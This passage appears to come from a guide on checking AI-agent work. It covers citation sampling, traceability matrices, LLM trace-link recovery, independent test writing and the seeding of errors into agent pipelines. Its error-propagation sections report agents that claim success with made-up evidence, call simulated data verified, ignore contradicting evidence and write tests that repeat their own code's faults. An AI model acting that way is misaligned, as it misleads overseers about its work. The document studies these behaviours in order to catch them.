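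*Cited but Not Verified* (2026), an evaluation of commercial research agents, warns that working links and relevant sources can lead readers to trust facts that may still be wrong. The electronics guide would have scored well on both link quality and source relevance.

### A review with limited time

Suppose a reviewer has an afternoon to check a briefing with 120 citations, each attached to one claim. A sensible plan is to check that every source exists and then, for the claims where a mistake would do the most harm, check that the source supports the claim.

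Software can look up most of the 120 sources in a few minutes. The reviewer should compare the title, authors and year with the reference, since a working link may lead to a different document. A source the search doesn't find is recorded as "not found" until somebody has searched the publisher's site or asked a librarian. While reading the briefing, the reviewer marks any number, date, legal duty or causal claim that has no citation. These go into the assumption register as assumed.

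Next, the reviewer sorts the cited claims by what would happen if they were false. Ten might be critical because they set a safety limit, a legal duty or an order that the company can't cancel. Another 30 might support the main argument, and 80 might be background. The reviewer checks all ten critical claims and ten from each of the other groups, chosen with random numbers. Choosing only claims that look suspicious would miss ones like the 55 °C figure, which looked fine. At five minutes each, the 30 checks take two and a half hours.

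The reviewer writes out the full claim, including units, place and date, then finds the relevant passage in the original document and copies it alongside. An agent's summary of the document isn't enough. The verdict is full support, partial support, no support or "can't tell". If the support is only partial, someone has to narrow the claim or find another source. For example, the electronics guide's statement that controllers are commonly rated to 55 °C doesn't support the claim that the cabinet never exceeds 55 °C.

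Suppose the reviewer finds no bad citations among the critical claims, one among the ten supporting claims and three among the ten background claims. Four failures in 30 checks is 13%, but that understates the overall rate because the sample included every critical claim and only an eighth of the background claims. Scaling each group up to its full size gives 0 + 3 + 24 = 27 bad citations out of 120, or about 23%. This estimate is rough because the samples are small.

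A random sample with no bad citations can still come from a group that has many. If ten random citations from a large group all support their claims, as many as 26% of the group could still be bad, because at that rate ten good ones in a row would happen about 5% of the time. With 30 good ones in a row, the limit is still about 10%, so the critical claims need a full check.

An automated checker can help a reviewer decide what to read next, as long as the reviewer also samples citations the checker accepted. If a cited source does not support a critical claim, the reviewer should check everything else from the same source or the same agent, because mistakes cluster.

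The approval entry should then record what the reviewer did: "existence checked for 120 of 120 citations; support checked for 30, including all ten critical claims; reliance not tested." Someone who later wants to use one of the 70 background claims outside the sample will know to check it first.

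## Following a requirement into design, code and tests

Once a team approves a requirement, people design, write code and test against its wording. Trace links let someone follow the requirement through that work and find everything that depends on it.

### Links in both directions

A forward link connects a requirement to the design, code and tests that follow from it, so someone who changes the requirement can find what else has to change. A backward link connects a piece of code or a test to the requirement behind it, so someone who finds an odd function can learn why it is there.

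Teams usually collect the links in a traceability matrix, a table with one row per requirement and columns for design, code and tests. The empty cells are the most informative. If a requirement has no test, nobody knows whether the product meets it. Code that can't be traced to a requirement is called orphan code. Either nobody asked for it or somebody forgot to write the requirement down.

A traceability matrix can't show that a requirement is no longer needed. The alignment function that brought down Ariane 5 would not have counted as orphan code, because the project still had a ten-year-old requirement for it.

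### A complete matrix with a false requirement

Suppose the controller team kept no assumption register, and the 55 °C line went into the approved requirements as R12. Its part of the matrix (invented, like the rest of the example) might look like this at release:

| Requirement | Source | Design and build | Test (all passed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R12: The controller shall operate up to 55 °C | Requirements draft, version 1 | Thermal calculation | Four days in a chamber at 55 °C |
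| R12.1: The chip shall not exceed 100 °C | R12; chip datasheet | Choice of chip | Chip temperature measured in the chamber: 100 °C |
| R12.2: The heat sink shall allow a rise of at most 3 °C per watt | R12.1 | Heat sink | Rise measured at 15 watts: 45 degrees |
| R12.3: The chip shall use at most 15 watts | R12.1 | Code that sets the chip's speed | Power measured at full load: 15 watts |
| R12.4: The software shall reject air temperatures above 55 °C as sensor errors | R12 | Code that reads the air sensor | Simulated reading of 60 °C: rejected |

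Every cell is full, so a manager would see 100% coverage. But the cabinet still reaches 70 °C, and the last row makes the mistake harder to find because, on a hot afternoon, the software will discard the readings that would have shown R12 to be false.

All five tests are verification, which checks whether a product conforms to its requirements. Validation checks whether the product meets the need, which here is to keep the pumps running all summer. (ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 also applies both terms to the requirements themselves.) The chamber test is verification even though it puts the controller in hot air, because the engineer took the temperature from R12. A validation test would use the actual temperature at the site, for example by running the controller in the closed cabinet in July.

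If the matrix had a column for evidence from outside the project, that cell would be empty beside R12.

A full row also doesn't prove that the code follows the design. *From What to How* (He, Chen and Cao, 2026) gave seven models class diagrams, which show the main parts of a program and how they relate, and asked for matching Java code. The diagram for a paper-review system let one user be an author, a reviewer and a co-chair at the same time. One model kept the role names but made each role a separate kind of user, so nobody could hold two. Anyone who matched design to code by name would still have recorded a good link. The models date from 2023 to January 2025, and newer ones may make this error less often.

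### How well models recover missing links

Many projects have few trace links to follow. Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* that companies often postpone updating links when code changes, and that code written by AI agents typically comes without any. Software can propose the missing links afterwards, a task researchers call trace link recovery. Its precision is the share of proposed links that are right, and its recall is the share of true links that the software finds.

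Accuracy would be a misleading measure because true links are rare. One standard test set, from a NASA instrument, has 22 requirements and 53 design elements. Only 45 of the 1,166 possible pairs are true links, so a program that labeled every pair "no link" would be right 96% of the time.

*TraceLLM* (Alturayeif, Ahmad and Hassine, 2026) gave GPT-4o mini one linked and one unlinked pair as examples, then asked about other pairs one at a time. On the NASA set, the model reached 40% precision and 82% recall. It did better at linking use cases (short descriptions of how someone uses a system) to test cases, with 58% precision and 93% recall. For links between requirements and US health-privacy rules, it reached 41% precision and 84% recall. Precision was highest, at 89%, for links between use cases and diagrams, but that result rests on only about ten true links because the researchers kept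 40% of each set for the final test.

Small changes in prompt wording had large effects. Adding "directly" to the question of whether a design element fulfils a requirement raised precision from 38% to 49% in a preliminary test without lowering recall. But when the smallest Llama model was given a prompt with that word, it rejected nearly every pair, and its recall fell to 6%. A team that changes models should therefore retest its prompt.

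*TraceLLM* covers only documents, and its models date from 2024. Banerjee and colleagues used GPT-5, in its August 2025 version, to link requirements to code in three public Java projects: eTour (tourism), iTrust (healthcare) and Dronology (drones). They compared a method that first searches for the 20 most similar files with methods that give the model the entire code. A cautious prompt simply asked which files had a link, while an inclusive prompt told the model to prefer false links to missed ones. In some versions, more agents then reviewed or debated the proposals. The precision and recall below are averages over the projects, and the last two columns are totals:

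| Method | Precision | Recall | Links to review | True links missed, of 987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search first, cautious prompt | 43.6% | 42.3% | 961 | 586 |
| All code, cautious prompt | 43.5% | 50.4% | 1,173 | 514 |
| All code, inclusive prompt | 17.8% | 80.9% | 4,759 | 199 |
| Inclusive prompt, then a critic | 26.9% | 66.5% | 2,655 | 347 |
| Debate, cautious prompt | 35.8% | 60.2% | 1,741 | 416 |
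| Debate, inclusive prompt | 24.5% | 71.0% | 3,062 | 305 |

The search step limits what any later step can find. In iTrust, the search retrieved the files for only 152 of the 286 true links, so even a perfect judge would have missed the other 134.

The inclusive prompt finds far more links but gives the reviewer much more work. For eTour, GPT-5 proposed 1,141 links with this prompt, of which 872 were wrong, and still missed 39 of the 308 true ones. At two minutes a link (an assumption, since the study didn't time anyone), a reviewer would need 38 hours, including 29 on wrong links. Checking all 6,728 possible pairs by hand would take about 224 hours. Reviewing the cautious prompt's links would take only 11 hours, but that prompt missed 120 true links. Switching from the cautious prompt to the inclusive one meant reviewing about ten more proposals for each extra true link in eTour, and about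 25 in iTrust.

A wrong link does more harm if a tired reviewer accepts it, because the matrix then shows an untested requirement as tested and nobody checks it again. A missing link causes trouble when something changes. Suppose the controller team learns about the 70 °C cabinet, corrects R12 and orders a new heat sink, but has no link from R12 to the code that reads the air sensor. The software will keep rejecting every reading above 55 °C.

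So the inclusive prompt seems worth its cost for requirements that affect safety, and the cautious one for finding your way around unfamiliar code.

Banerjee and colleagues also read the requirements and code to see why the methods missed links. One eTour requirement covers feedback from tourists, but in one of the files that implement it, only 30 of the 281 lines check visits. Another file shares no vocabulary with the requirement. The eTour team wrote their comments in Italian, and the English translation of one comment is wrong. It describes a function as returning nothing when it finds a match, but the function returns nothing when it doesn't find one. The researchers think comments like this can mislead a model that reads all the code, in which case an old translation mistake would cause a wrong trace link.

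Recall can be measured on these test sets only because somebody has already listed the true links. Few working projects have such a list. Dąbrowski and colleagues linked a real project's goals and issue reports to its chat discussions, and could report only how many of the top five suggestions were right. A team without a list can estimate recall by tracing a few randomly chosen requirements by hand and calculating what share of the links they find the model also found.

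### Citing a requirement on every line

Recording links while writing the code may be easier than recovering them later. In *Citation Discipline in Spec-Driven Development*, Panda (2026) tested a format in which every substantive line of code has a comment with a requirement number, such as REQ-003.1.2. A short program collects the numbers in the code and flags any that aren't in the specification. With one search, someone who changes a requirement can also find all the code that cites it.

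Panda had Claude Sonnet 4.6 complete 20 Python tasks and GLM-5-turbo complete 50. Each model did each of its tasks three times under each of four conditions, for 840 programs in total. One condition required the comments, one used the same numbered specification without them, and two used other specification formats. Panda then planted extra functions, unauthorized imports of other software and needless optimizations, none of which broke a functional test. With comments, the check detected 86.4% of these additions in Claude's programs and 88.0% in GLM's, and it raised no false alarms in 210 checks of unaltered programs.

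These rates are weak evidence of how well the check would catch additions that a model makes by itself. The check looks for citations of requirements that don't exist, so it caught planted lines that cited invented numbers such as REQ-099.1.1 and missed those with no citation. The detection rate mostly reflects how many planted lines carried a false number. In the 210 unaltered programs, the models never cited a requirement that didn't exist, so the check had no natural errors to find. Panda recommends also flagging lines with no citation, which would close one gap. The other three conditions scored 0%, but only because their code contained no numbers to check. A person reviewing that code might still have noticed the additions.

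The check also doesn't establish whether a valid requirement number belongs to the code beside it. If a programmer typed "below" for "above" and the controller rejected every reading under 55 °C, the line could still cite R12.4 and pass. Even if the code does exactly what R12.4 requires and every citation is correct, the check won't reveal that the requirement itself is false.

The comments made the models' output less consistent. Panda compared programs written for the same task in separate sessions, on a scale where 1 means identical. Average similarity fell from 0.745 to 0.535 for Claude and from 0.644 to 0.510 for GLM. Panda attributes this to models placing the citations differently each time. The comparison removed all comments first, so their placement can't have lowered the scores directly, but having to cite may have changed how the models laid out the code. For GLM, the drop was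 largest on easy tasks and not statistically detectable on hard ones. Every program passed its functional tests, so the inconsistency probably matters most to people who want to compare versions.

In *ReqToCode*, Schlathölter (2026) proposes a stricter version in which the links are part of the program. A tool reads the project's requirements database and creates a named code element for each requirement. Programmers refer to these elements in the code and tests. If someone refers to a requirement that doesn't exist, the program won't compile, so it can't run. An invented number in a comment doesn't stop the program from compiling, so somebody has to run the separate check to catch it.

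When a project withdraws a requirement, programmers first get warnings wherever the code still refers to it. Later the tool deletes the requirement's element, and the program won't compile until they deal with each reference. The tool can also count the references to a requirement at any time. In Schlathölter's example, the count shows that a draft requirement to log validation failures has no code or tests.

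If someone corrected R12.4 from 55 °C to 70 °C, the old code would still compile because the requirement would keep its name. The tool therefore compares dates and flags any requirement that changed more recently than its code. It can't check the link to the controller's heat sink, because that link runs through a purchase order, which isn't compiled. That link would still need a traceability matrix.

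Schlathölter acknowledges that the method guarantees only that a link is present, not that the code behind it is right. The method also can't detect code whose author left the link out, a gap it shares with Panda's check. The paper demonstrates the method with an example and with Schlathölter's own tool, which traces its own requirements. It gives no measurements of errors caught or time spent.

### Tests that repeat the code's mistakes

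A link from a requirement to a passing test is only as reliable as the test. Suppose the code that reads the air sensor rejects a reading of exactly 55 °C, although R12.4 says to reject only readings above that. A tester who works from the requirement expects the software to accept 55 °C, so the test fails and exposes the fault. A tester who reads the code first may conclude that 55 °C counts as too hot and expect a rejection. That test passes, and the matrix row for R12.4 is complete even though the code violates the requirement.

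Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how often this happens with language models. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten programs per task for three public collections of Python tasks. The researchers kept programs that ran but gave wrong answers and dropped those that failed more than half of the reference tests. For each task, they then chose the program whose fault was hardest to find. A generated test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

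When a model wrote tests in the conversation where it had written the faulty code, the tests found about 14% of the faults, compared with about 25% when it wrote them in a new conversation from the task description alone. All five models did better without the code.

Once a model has seen the code, it seems to make little use of the description. Adding the code to the description lowered detection by 13.2 percentage points on average, and then removing the description lowered it by another 1.9. A faulty program in the conversation makes the model more likely to write a test that matches it, as with the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues found.

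Prompting the models to summarize the code first, reason step by step, or question their own tests afterwards didn't help. Models that saw the code and used any of these methods found 13 to 16 percentage points fewer faults than they did from the description alone. When Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned its own tests, it wrote 7,789, compared with 4,374 from the description, but still found fewer faults.

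The usual measures of test quality would not have revealed the problem. The models' tests ran at least 95% of the program's lines on average, whether the models wrote them from the description or in the same conversation as the code. Tests written from the description often triggered the faulty behaviour less frequently, yet detected more faults. This suggests that the difference lies in the tests' expected answers, as in the 55 °C case, though Konstantinou and colleagues didn't examine those answers directly.

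Konstantinou and colleagues let the models repair only tests that wouldn't run, a limit that Charoosaei and colleagues did not set. Showing a model the code is therefore enough to cause harm.

The 25% figure isn't a general detection rate, because the researchers chose faults that were hard to find and the tasks were much smaller than most real software. The study also covers only cases where the code was already wrong. It is better evidence for the gap between the two ways of working, which held even when the researchers made some task descriptions vague.

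### Keeping tests independent

The simplest precaution is to write the tests before the code. If the code already exists, the team can start a new session that contains only the requirement and the names, inputs and outputs of the functions to test. Summarizing the code instead did slightly worse than any other method in the study. The new session also needs restricted file access, because an agent that can open the project's files can read the code.

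An agent may repair a test that doesn't run, but it shouldn't change the expected answer to make the test pass. When a test fails, someone should compare both the test and the code with the requirement before changing either. The provenance record for each test can state whether its writer had seen the code, which helps a reviewer judge how strongly a pass suggests that the code meets the requirement.

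Tests written from requirements need checking too. Folorunsho and Reza (2026), in *AI-Driven Test Case Generation from Natural Language Requirements*, reviewed 26 studies of tools that generate such tests and found none that met all six of their quality criteria, which include keeping trace links and controlling invented content. The independent tests in Konstantinou and colleagues' study also missed three quarters of the faults. The same model wrote the code and the tests, and it can misread an ambiguous sentence the same way in a new session. A different model or a person might read the sentence differently, though the study didn't test that.

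A tester who has never seen the controller's code will still expect it to reject 60 °C, because R12.4 requires it. For the few requirements that could stop the pumps, at least one test should use data from outside the project. If the site has a temperature log from last July, the test engineer can feed those readings into the software and see it reject the 70 °C ones as sensor errors.

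## Measuring how far errors travel before they are noticed

If the test engineer runs the site's July readings through the software, they will find the error in R12 two stages after the requirements draft. That is only one error in one project. Someone deciding how much checking a pipeline needs would want to know how far its errors usually travel and how many reach the end unnoticed.

Researchers measure how far errors travel either by reading failed runs or by seeding, which means planting known errors and following them. Failed runs contain the mistakes that agents really make, but the reader has to judge where each one began while already knowing how the run ended. Many errors that agents caught in time are in successful runs, so failed runs alone can't show what share of errors gets through. Seeding can, because researchers know where each planted error entered and can count how many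 are caught. However, the result depends on which errors they plant.

### What 95 failed runs contained

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Of these, 88 came from Who&When, a public collection of failed attempts at research questions. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault whose consequences reached the failure and each hop, meaning a point where later work reused that fault. They defined the symptom as the step where the run gave its final wrong answer or stopped.

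In the Who&When runs, the median error originated 18% of the way through the run. The median distance from origin to symptom was 5.5 steps, or 67% of the run, and the longest was 126 steps. Across all 95 runs, the median error made five hops. Distances in steps depend heavily on the system. One system's runs had a median length of nine steps and a median distance of five, while the other's had a median length of 33 and a median distance of 18. Because the symptom is always at the end of the run, these figures measure how long an error lasted, although someone could have noticed it earlier.

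In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), an observation or message contradicted the mistaken belief before the symptom appeared. In 32 of those 68, this evidence was already available when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs an agent received it and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these two groups make up 88% of the 68 runs. For example, one verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

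An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs (31%). Agents responded in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but not the belief behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

These figures cover only failed runs. An agent that used the evidence and fully corrected its error would often have succeeded, so its run would not be in the collection. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general, and the absence of a full repair in these runs doesn't mean that agents never manage one.

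The labels are also uncertain. Claude read each run and filled in 38 fields under a written protocol, and nobody has measured whether human readers would agree with it. The Who&When runs allow one partial check, because people had already labelled the step in each run whose correction would have avoided the failure. The step Claude labelled as the error's origin was earlier than theirs in 37 of the 88 runs, often because a plan contained the wrong assumption before anyone acted on it, and later in 11. The two labels were within one step of each other in 52 runs.

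The researchers also left out seven very long logs, which may have contained some of the longest distances. All the tasks ran in sandboxes (closed test environments), and in 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system. We can therefore learn little from the study about errors that lead to actions such as ordering a heat sink.

In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the orchestrator. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The measured distance from error to symptom in such a run depends partly on when the filter acted, so a log should record how each run ended.

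### When a coding agent's mistake becomes visible

Zhao and colleagues, who described the agent that built a website in the wrong folder, annotated 1,794 coding-agent runs, of which 1,184 failed. A model drafted the labels, and two people then checked each failed run independently. Their agreement was high (0.78 to 0.94, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The two studies chose different start and end points:

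| | Teams of agents | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 95 | 1,184 |
| Start of the distance | Earliest fault that led to the failure | Error that decided the failure, which may not be the first |
| Median start | 18% of the way through | Step 7, in runs with a median of 27 steps |
| End of the distance | Final wrong output or end of the run | First visible sign of trouble |
| Typical distance | 5.5 steps | About 9 steps (from step 7 to step 16) |
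| Labels | A model's | A model's draft, finalized by people |

Both studies found that the errors that lead to a failure usually occur in roughly the first quarter of the run. Their figures for how far errors travel are not comparable, because one measures the distance to the final output and the other to the first warning.

In the coding runs, the median gap between the error and the point after which the agent never recovered was only one step, and 39% of runs had no gap at all. Subtracting the median step of the error (7) from the median step of that point (about 12) gives five steps instead, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. The nine-step delay before a visible sign is also a difference between medians, and it leaves out the roughly 28% of failed runs that never showed one. The error stayed hidden longest in those runs, so the true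 delay is probably longer.

Zhao and colleagues also read the 610 successful runs and found that 71% of them, about 433, had recovered from at least one error. An error decided the outcome in another 1,184 runs, so roughly a quarter of the runs with an error still succeeded, though the errors in successful runs may have been milder. Warning signs appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one before the point of no return in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones.

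The most common cause of failure, at 31%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an assumption about the task or its surroundings without checking it. The 55 °C line is an example. The researchers also had a second model read unfinished runs and judge whether they were already unrecoverable. It identified 18% of the unrecoverable runs when given only the task's name, and 29% when also given the main requirements. For false premises, adding the requirements raised the share from 15% to 32%. Even so, the model flagged fewer than one in ten failures before they became unrecoverable.

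An agent's own report is an unreliable sign that an error has been noticed. In 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success with made-up evidence, usually after the run was beyond recovery. The seven models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Teams that weaken an error

Later agents can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three models in a row write about subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire, each seeing what the earlier ones had written. They ran 500 of these chains and scored each answer from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers whose claims were less supported by reference facts. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

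They also matched claims from one answer to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of claims, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases, it spoiled or removed a claim that had been true. Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, so the chain lost some correct detail along with the errors.

The order of the models explains part of the improvement. The published averages match to six decimal places if GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third, so the fall could mean that LLaMA scores better than GPT-5.3. In tests of other orders, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338 when GPT-5.3 wrote last, compared with its average of 0.418 when it wrote first. That suggests a real reduction, but only a little over half as large as the headline one. The scoring also relies partly on how similar two sentences are in meaning, and "up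 to 55 °C" is very similar to "up to 70 °C". The paper also describes chains with planted errors but gives no separate results for them.

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran each team of agents twice on the same question, once normally and once after planting an error by changing a detail such as a name, date or quantity. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when every agent that read the shared input received the error, but by only about 2 to 4 points when just one did, presumably because the others still had the right information.

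The 55 °C line is in the approved requirements, so everyone on the controller project receives it. If the thermal engineer alone had misread a correct figure, the test engineer would still have had the right one, and the chamber test might have caught the mistake.

The drop may be small partly because some of these teams were already weak. One answered only 34% of questions correctly before the researchers planted any errors, so the errors could lower its score only on those questions.

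Having a second source of the same information also seems to matter in other kinds of failure. In a study of more than 29,000 runs, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) disrupted messages between agents, for example by dropping or damaging them. Flat teams still succeeded in 53.0% of the disrupted runs, compared with about 3% for teams that worked in sequence or under a hierarchy. Nearly all of this advantage came from the handoff that carries evidence to the agent that verifies or decides, where flat teams often had another route to the same evidence. At earlier handoffs, the structures differed by less than 0.7 points.

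In that study, 20.7% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate signal. The share was 76.2% when part of a message was missing. These failures were faults in delivery, so the rates may not apply to false statements that arrive intact.

### Predicting the effect from single agents

Testing every possible team with every error would take too many runs, so Yu and colleagues built a model called REPA to predict how a team would react from measurements of its members. A judge compares the clean and altered runs and scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. REPA then estimates how changes in earlier work combine to change an agent's input, and how much of that change reaches its output. To predict the effect on the final answer, it multiplies these effects along each path through the team and adds the results.

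Suppose three agents in a row pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 of any change in their input. The final answer then changes by 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.36 of the original change. If a second path carries another 0.2, the total is 0.56. The real model uses matrices instead of single numbers because it tracks four kinds of error, and one kind can turn into another. For example, a factual error in the input might produce an irrelevant answer.

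REPA was good at ranking conditions by how much they would change the final answer. On new questions, its rankings had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ones, compared with 0.47 for a simpler method that related the planted error directly to the final answer. REPA was only slightly better than the simpler method at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.22 to 0.24 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.25 to 0.26.

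The average correlation was 0.81 on ErrPropBench-10, the researchers' own set of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and question collections. For the DNA questions, the predicted rankings and sizes were both accurate. For photosynthesis, the ranking was still good (0.82), but the predicted sizes were off by 0.39 on average.

A team could therefore use this approach to choose between designs, but not to estimate how many errors will get through, because the scores measure how much the text changes rather than the chance of a wrong answer. The judge in these prediction tests also received information about the planted error, though it was told not to use it as evidence. The tests used only three Qwen models to run the agents.

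### Repeating an error or reporting it

The wrong rule for deciding which errors count as surviving can produce an effect that isn't there. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) withdrew a claim from the study's June 2026 version, which had reported that the hallucination rate rose from 0.492 to 0.658 when agents saw everything their teammates wrote, and called this contamination.

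In these experiments, three agents plan a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong destination. Another agent might catch the mistake and write "the booking record lists Lisbon, but the task says Barcelona". A judge model that flags any statement incompatible with the facts will count this correction as an error. Agents write more such corrections when they can see each other's work, so the measured error rate rises even if no agent accepts the wrong destination.

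The June runs had not saved the agents' full outputs, so Rodrigues rescored 1,832 outputs from a later, unpublished version of the experiment. Three judge models labelled each fact as asserted wrongly, attributed to another source, asserted correctly or absent. Sharing raised the rate of wrong values by 0.200 when every mention was counted. When only wrong values that an agent asserted as its own were counted, the change was −0.021 (95% interval −0.046 to +0.004), so there was no detectable increase. The booking agent's two teammates produced 50 outputs after seeing its messages. The judges found that 49 of these attributed the wrong destination to another source and one gave the right destination.

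No person has checked these labels yet, and only ten of the trials behind the main comparison used full sharing. In 40 new trials per condition, sharing lowered the rate of asserted errors by 0.051 if both judges had to agree, but raised it by 0.016 if one judge was enough. The agents' instructions also told them to point out discrepancies. When Rodrigues removed those instructions, sharing lowered the rate under both rules.

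The result was clearest for Claude Opus 5.5, the newest model tested as an agent. In 16 trials per condition, sharing cut its rate of asserted errors from 0.156 to 0.018, while mentions of wrong values increased. A judge that counts mentions would have rated these teams as worse.

The first rescoring cost US$2.71 for 5,757 calls to the judges, so cost is no reason to skip the extra labels.

### Content lost in repeated editing

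Seeding tracks errors that someone planted deliberately. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how many new errors build up as a model repeatedly edits a document. They gave models pairs of tasks in which the second undoes the first, such as splitting an accounting ledger into files by category and then merging the files back into one. If the model makes no mistakes, the result matches the original ledger. Software compared the contents of the two versions, so reordering a recipe's ingredients didn't count as an error, but changing 200 g of butter to 800 g did.

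By this measure, documents had lost about half their content after 20 edits, averaged across 19 models. The three best models kept about three quarters on average (Gemini 3.1 Pro 80.9%, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT-5.4 71.5%). But 17 of the 19 models returned Python code essentially intact. Giving four of the models basic tools for editing files and running code made their results slightly worse. Much stronger models have come out since, so current losses may be smaller.

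Results after two edits were a poor guide to results after twenty. GPT-5 kept 91.5% of document content after two edits and 48.3% after twenty, while Kimi K2.5 kept 91.1% and then 64.1%. If every pair of edits had removed the same proportion as the first, GPT-5 would have ended at about 41% and Kimi K2.5 at about 39%. A team whose documents go through many rounds of editing should therefore run tests that are just as long.

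The round-trip method is useful because it needs no answer key. The controller team could have a model convert all the requirements to Fahrenheit and back, then look for differences. But the method finds only errors that the editing introduces. An existing error like the 55 °C line would become 131 °F, return as 55 °C and show no difference.

### Seeding errors in a copy of your own pipeline

Published rates come from other people's models and tasks, so a team that needs a rate for its own pipeline has to measure it. The team should run the test in a copy of the pipeline that can't place orders, send messages or write to the live project's files and memory. If people take part, they should know that some documents may contain planted errors, though not which ones. Someone outside the test should keep a list of every planted error so that none ends up in real work.

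The team first chooses which errors to plant, and the best guide is a list of mistakes it has found before. Without one, it could use a wrong but plausible number, a missing condition, a guess reworded as a fact and a claim that its cited source doesn't support. Yu and colleagues asked for a minimal, fluent edit that leaves everything else unchanged. This is a good rule because readers may notice a clumsy edit for its wording rather than its error.

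The type of error makes a large difference. *AgentCheck (2026)* changes what an agent's tools return and records what follows. In its tests, agents in five set-ups passed about 92% of the cases in which a tool malfunctioned but only 48% of those with bad data. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents? (2026)* introduces faults inside the model by corrupting its weights, but few teams will need to do this.

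For each planted error, the team writes down in advance what later work would look like if someone relied on the error. Suppose the controller project now has the site's log and a correct requirement of 70 °C, and the team changes the requirement to 55 °C for the test. A design that uses the false figure will allow the heat sink a rise of 3 °C per watt instead of 2. Someone reading the heat sink order without a note of this difference could easily miss the error.

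Each altered copy needs a clean copy that goes through the same stages. Otherwise, a reviewer who rejects lines at random will appear to catch errors. Each altered copy should ideally contain only one error, because finding one may make a reviewer look harder for others. This is often too expensive with human reviewers, so the team may have to put several errors in one document and accept a less certain result.

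The team then saves the output of every stage and should first confirm that the error arrived. Zhou and colleagues separated the faults they had scheduled from the 15,882 that reached their target, because a run that stops early doesn't show whether the error would have been caught. At each later stage, someone labels the error using Rodrigues's four categories. "The requirement says 55 °C, but the site measured 70 °C" counts as reporting the error, and the team should check whether anyone then fixed it.

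An error can disappear from the text and still affect the product or decision. Even if the safety argument doesn't mention temperature, the false figure may determine the size of the heat sink. The last check should therefore be on the product or decision itself, in this case whether the controller would work at 70 °C.

### A worked example with 40 seeded errors

Suppose the team prepares 43 altered copies and three crash before the requirements review. The other 40 errors arrive, ten of each of the four types. These invented results show what might happen to them:

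| Stage | Errors arriving | Stopped here | Still in use | Share of the 40 still in use (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements review | 40 | 10 | 30 | 75% (60–86%) |
| Design | 30 | 6 | 24 | 60% (45–74%) |
| Testing | 24 | 6 | 18 | 45% (31–60%) |
| Safety argument | 18 | 0 | 18 | 45% (31–60%) |

The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation. If p is the share surviving and n is the number of errors, the limits are

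(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval.

If 18 of 40 errors survive, the estimated survival rate is 45%, with a confidence interval from 31% to 60%. A team needs about four times as many errors to halve the width of the interval. If none of the 40 errors had survived, the true rate could still be as high as 9%.

The escape probability at each gate is the share of errors reaching it that get through. At testing, 18 of 24 errors got through, a measured probability of 75% (interval 55% to 88%). All 18 errors that reached the safety argument got through, a measured probability of 100% (interval 82% to 100%).

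The median distance is two stages, counting a catch at the requirements review as zero. The 22 caught errors travelled only 0.8 stages on average, but that average leaves out the 18 that nobody caught. The mean for all 40 can't be calculated because those 18 have no end point, but the median can because more than half of the errors were caught.

Suppose reviewers rejected the same lines in three of the 40 clean copies, where those lines were correct. Then most of the 22 catches are probably real. If they had rejected the lines in 20 of the 40, the catches would be very little evidence that reviewers had noticed the errors.

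The overall survival rate of 45% depends on the mix of errors. Suppose eight of the ten wrong numbers survived, along with six missing conditions, three guesses reworded as facts and one unsupported citation. If 70% of the team's real errors are wrong numbers and the other three types make up 10% each, the expected survival rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.1 × (60% + 30% + 10%) = 66%. The rate for each type is also uncertain, since eight survivors out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 49% to 94%.

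The intervals assume that the 40 results are independent. They may not be if the team planted five errors in each of eight documents, because a careless reviewer could miss all five in a document. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of errors by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per document and ρ is the correlation between results in the same document. With a correlation of 0.2, the 40 errors provide as much information as about 22 independent ones (40 ÷ 1.8), and the interval widens to 27–65%.

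After changing the pipeline, the team can plant the same 40 errors again and compare the results pair by pair. Suppose 10 now survive instead of 18, because the new version stopped nine errors that the old one had missed and missed one that the old one had stopped. If the change had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as nine to one, in either direction, would happen only about 2% of the time. If the team compared only the intervals, the improvement could look like luck, because the new interval of 14–40% overlaps the old one.

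## Deciding where to place checks

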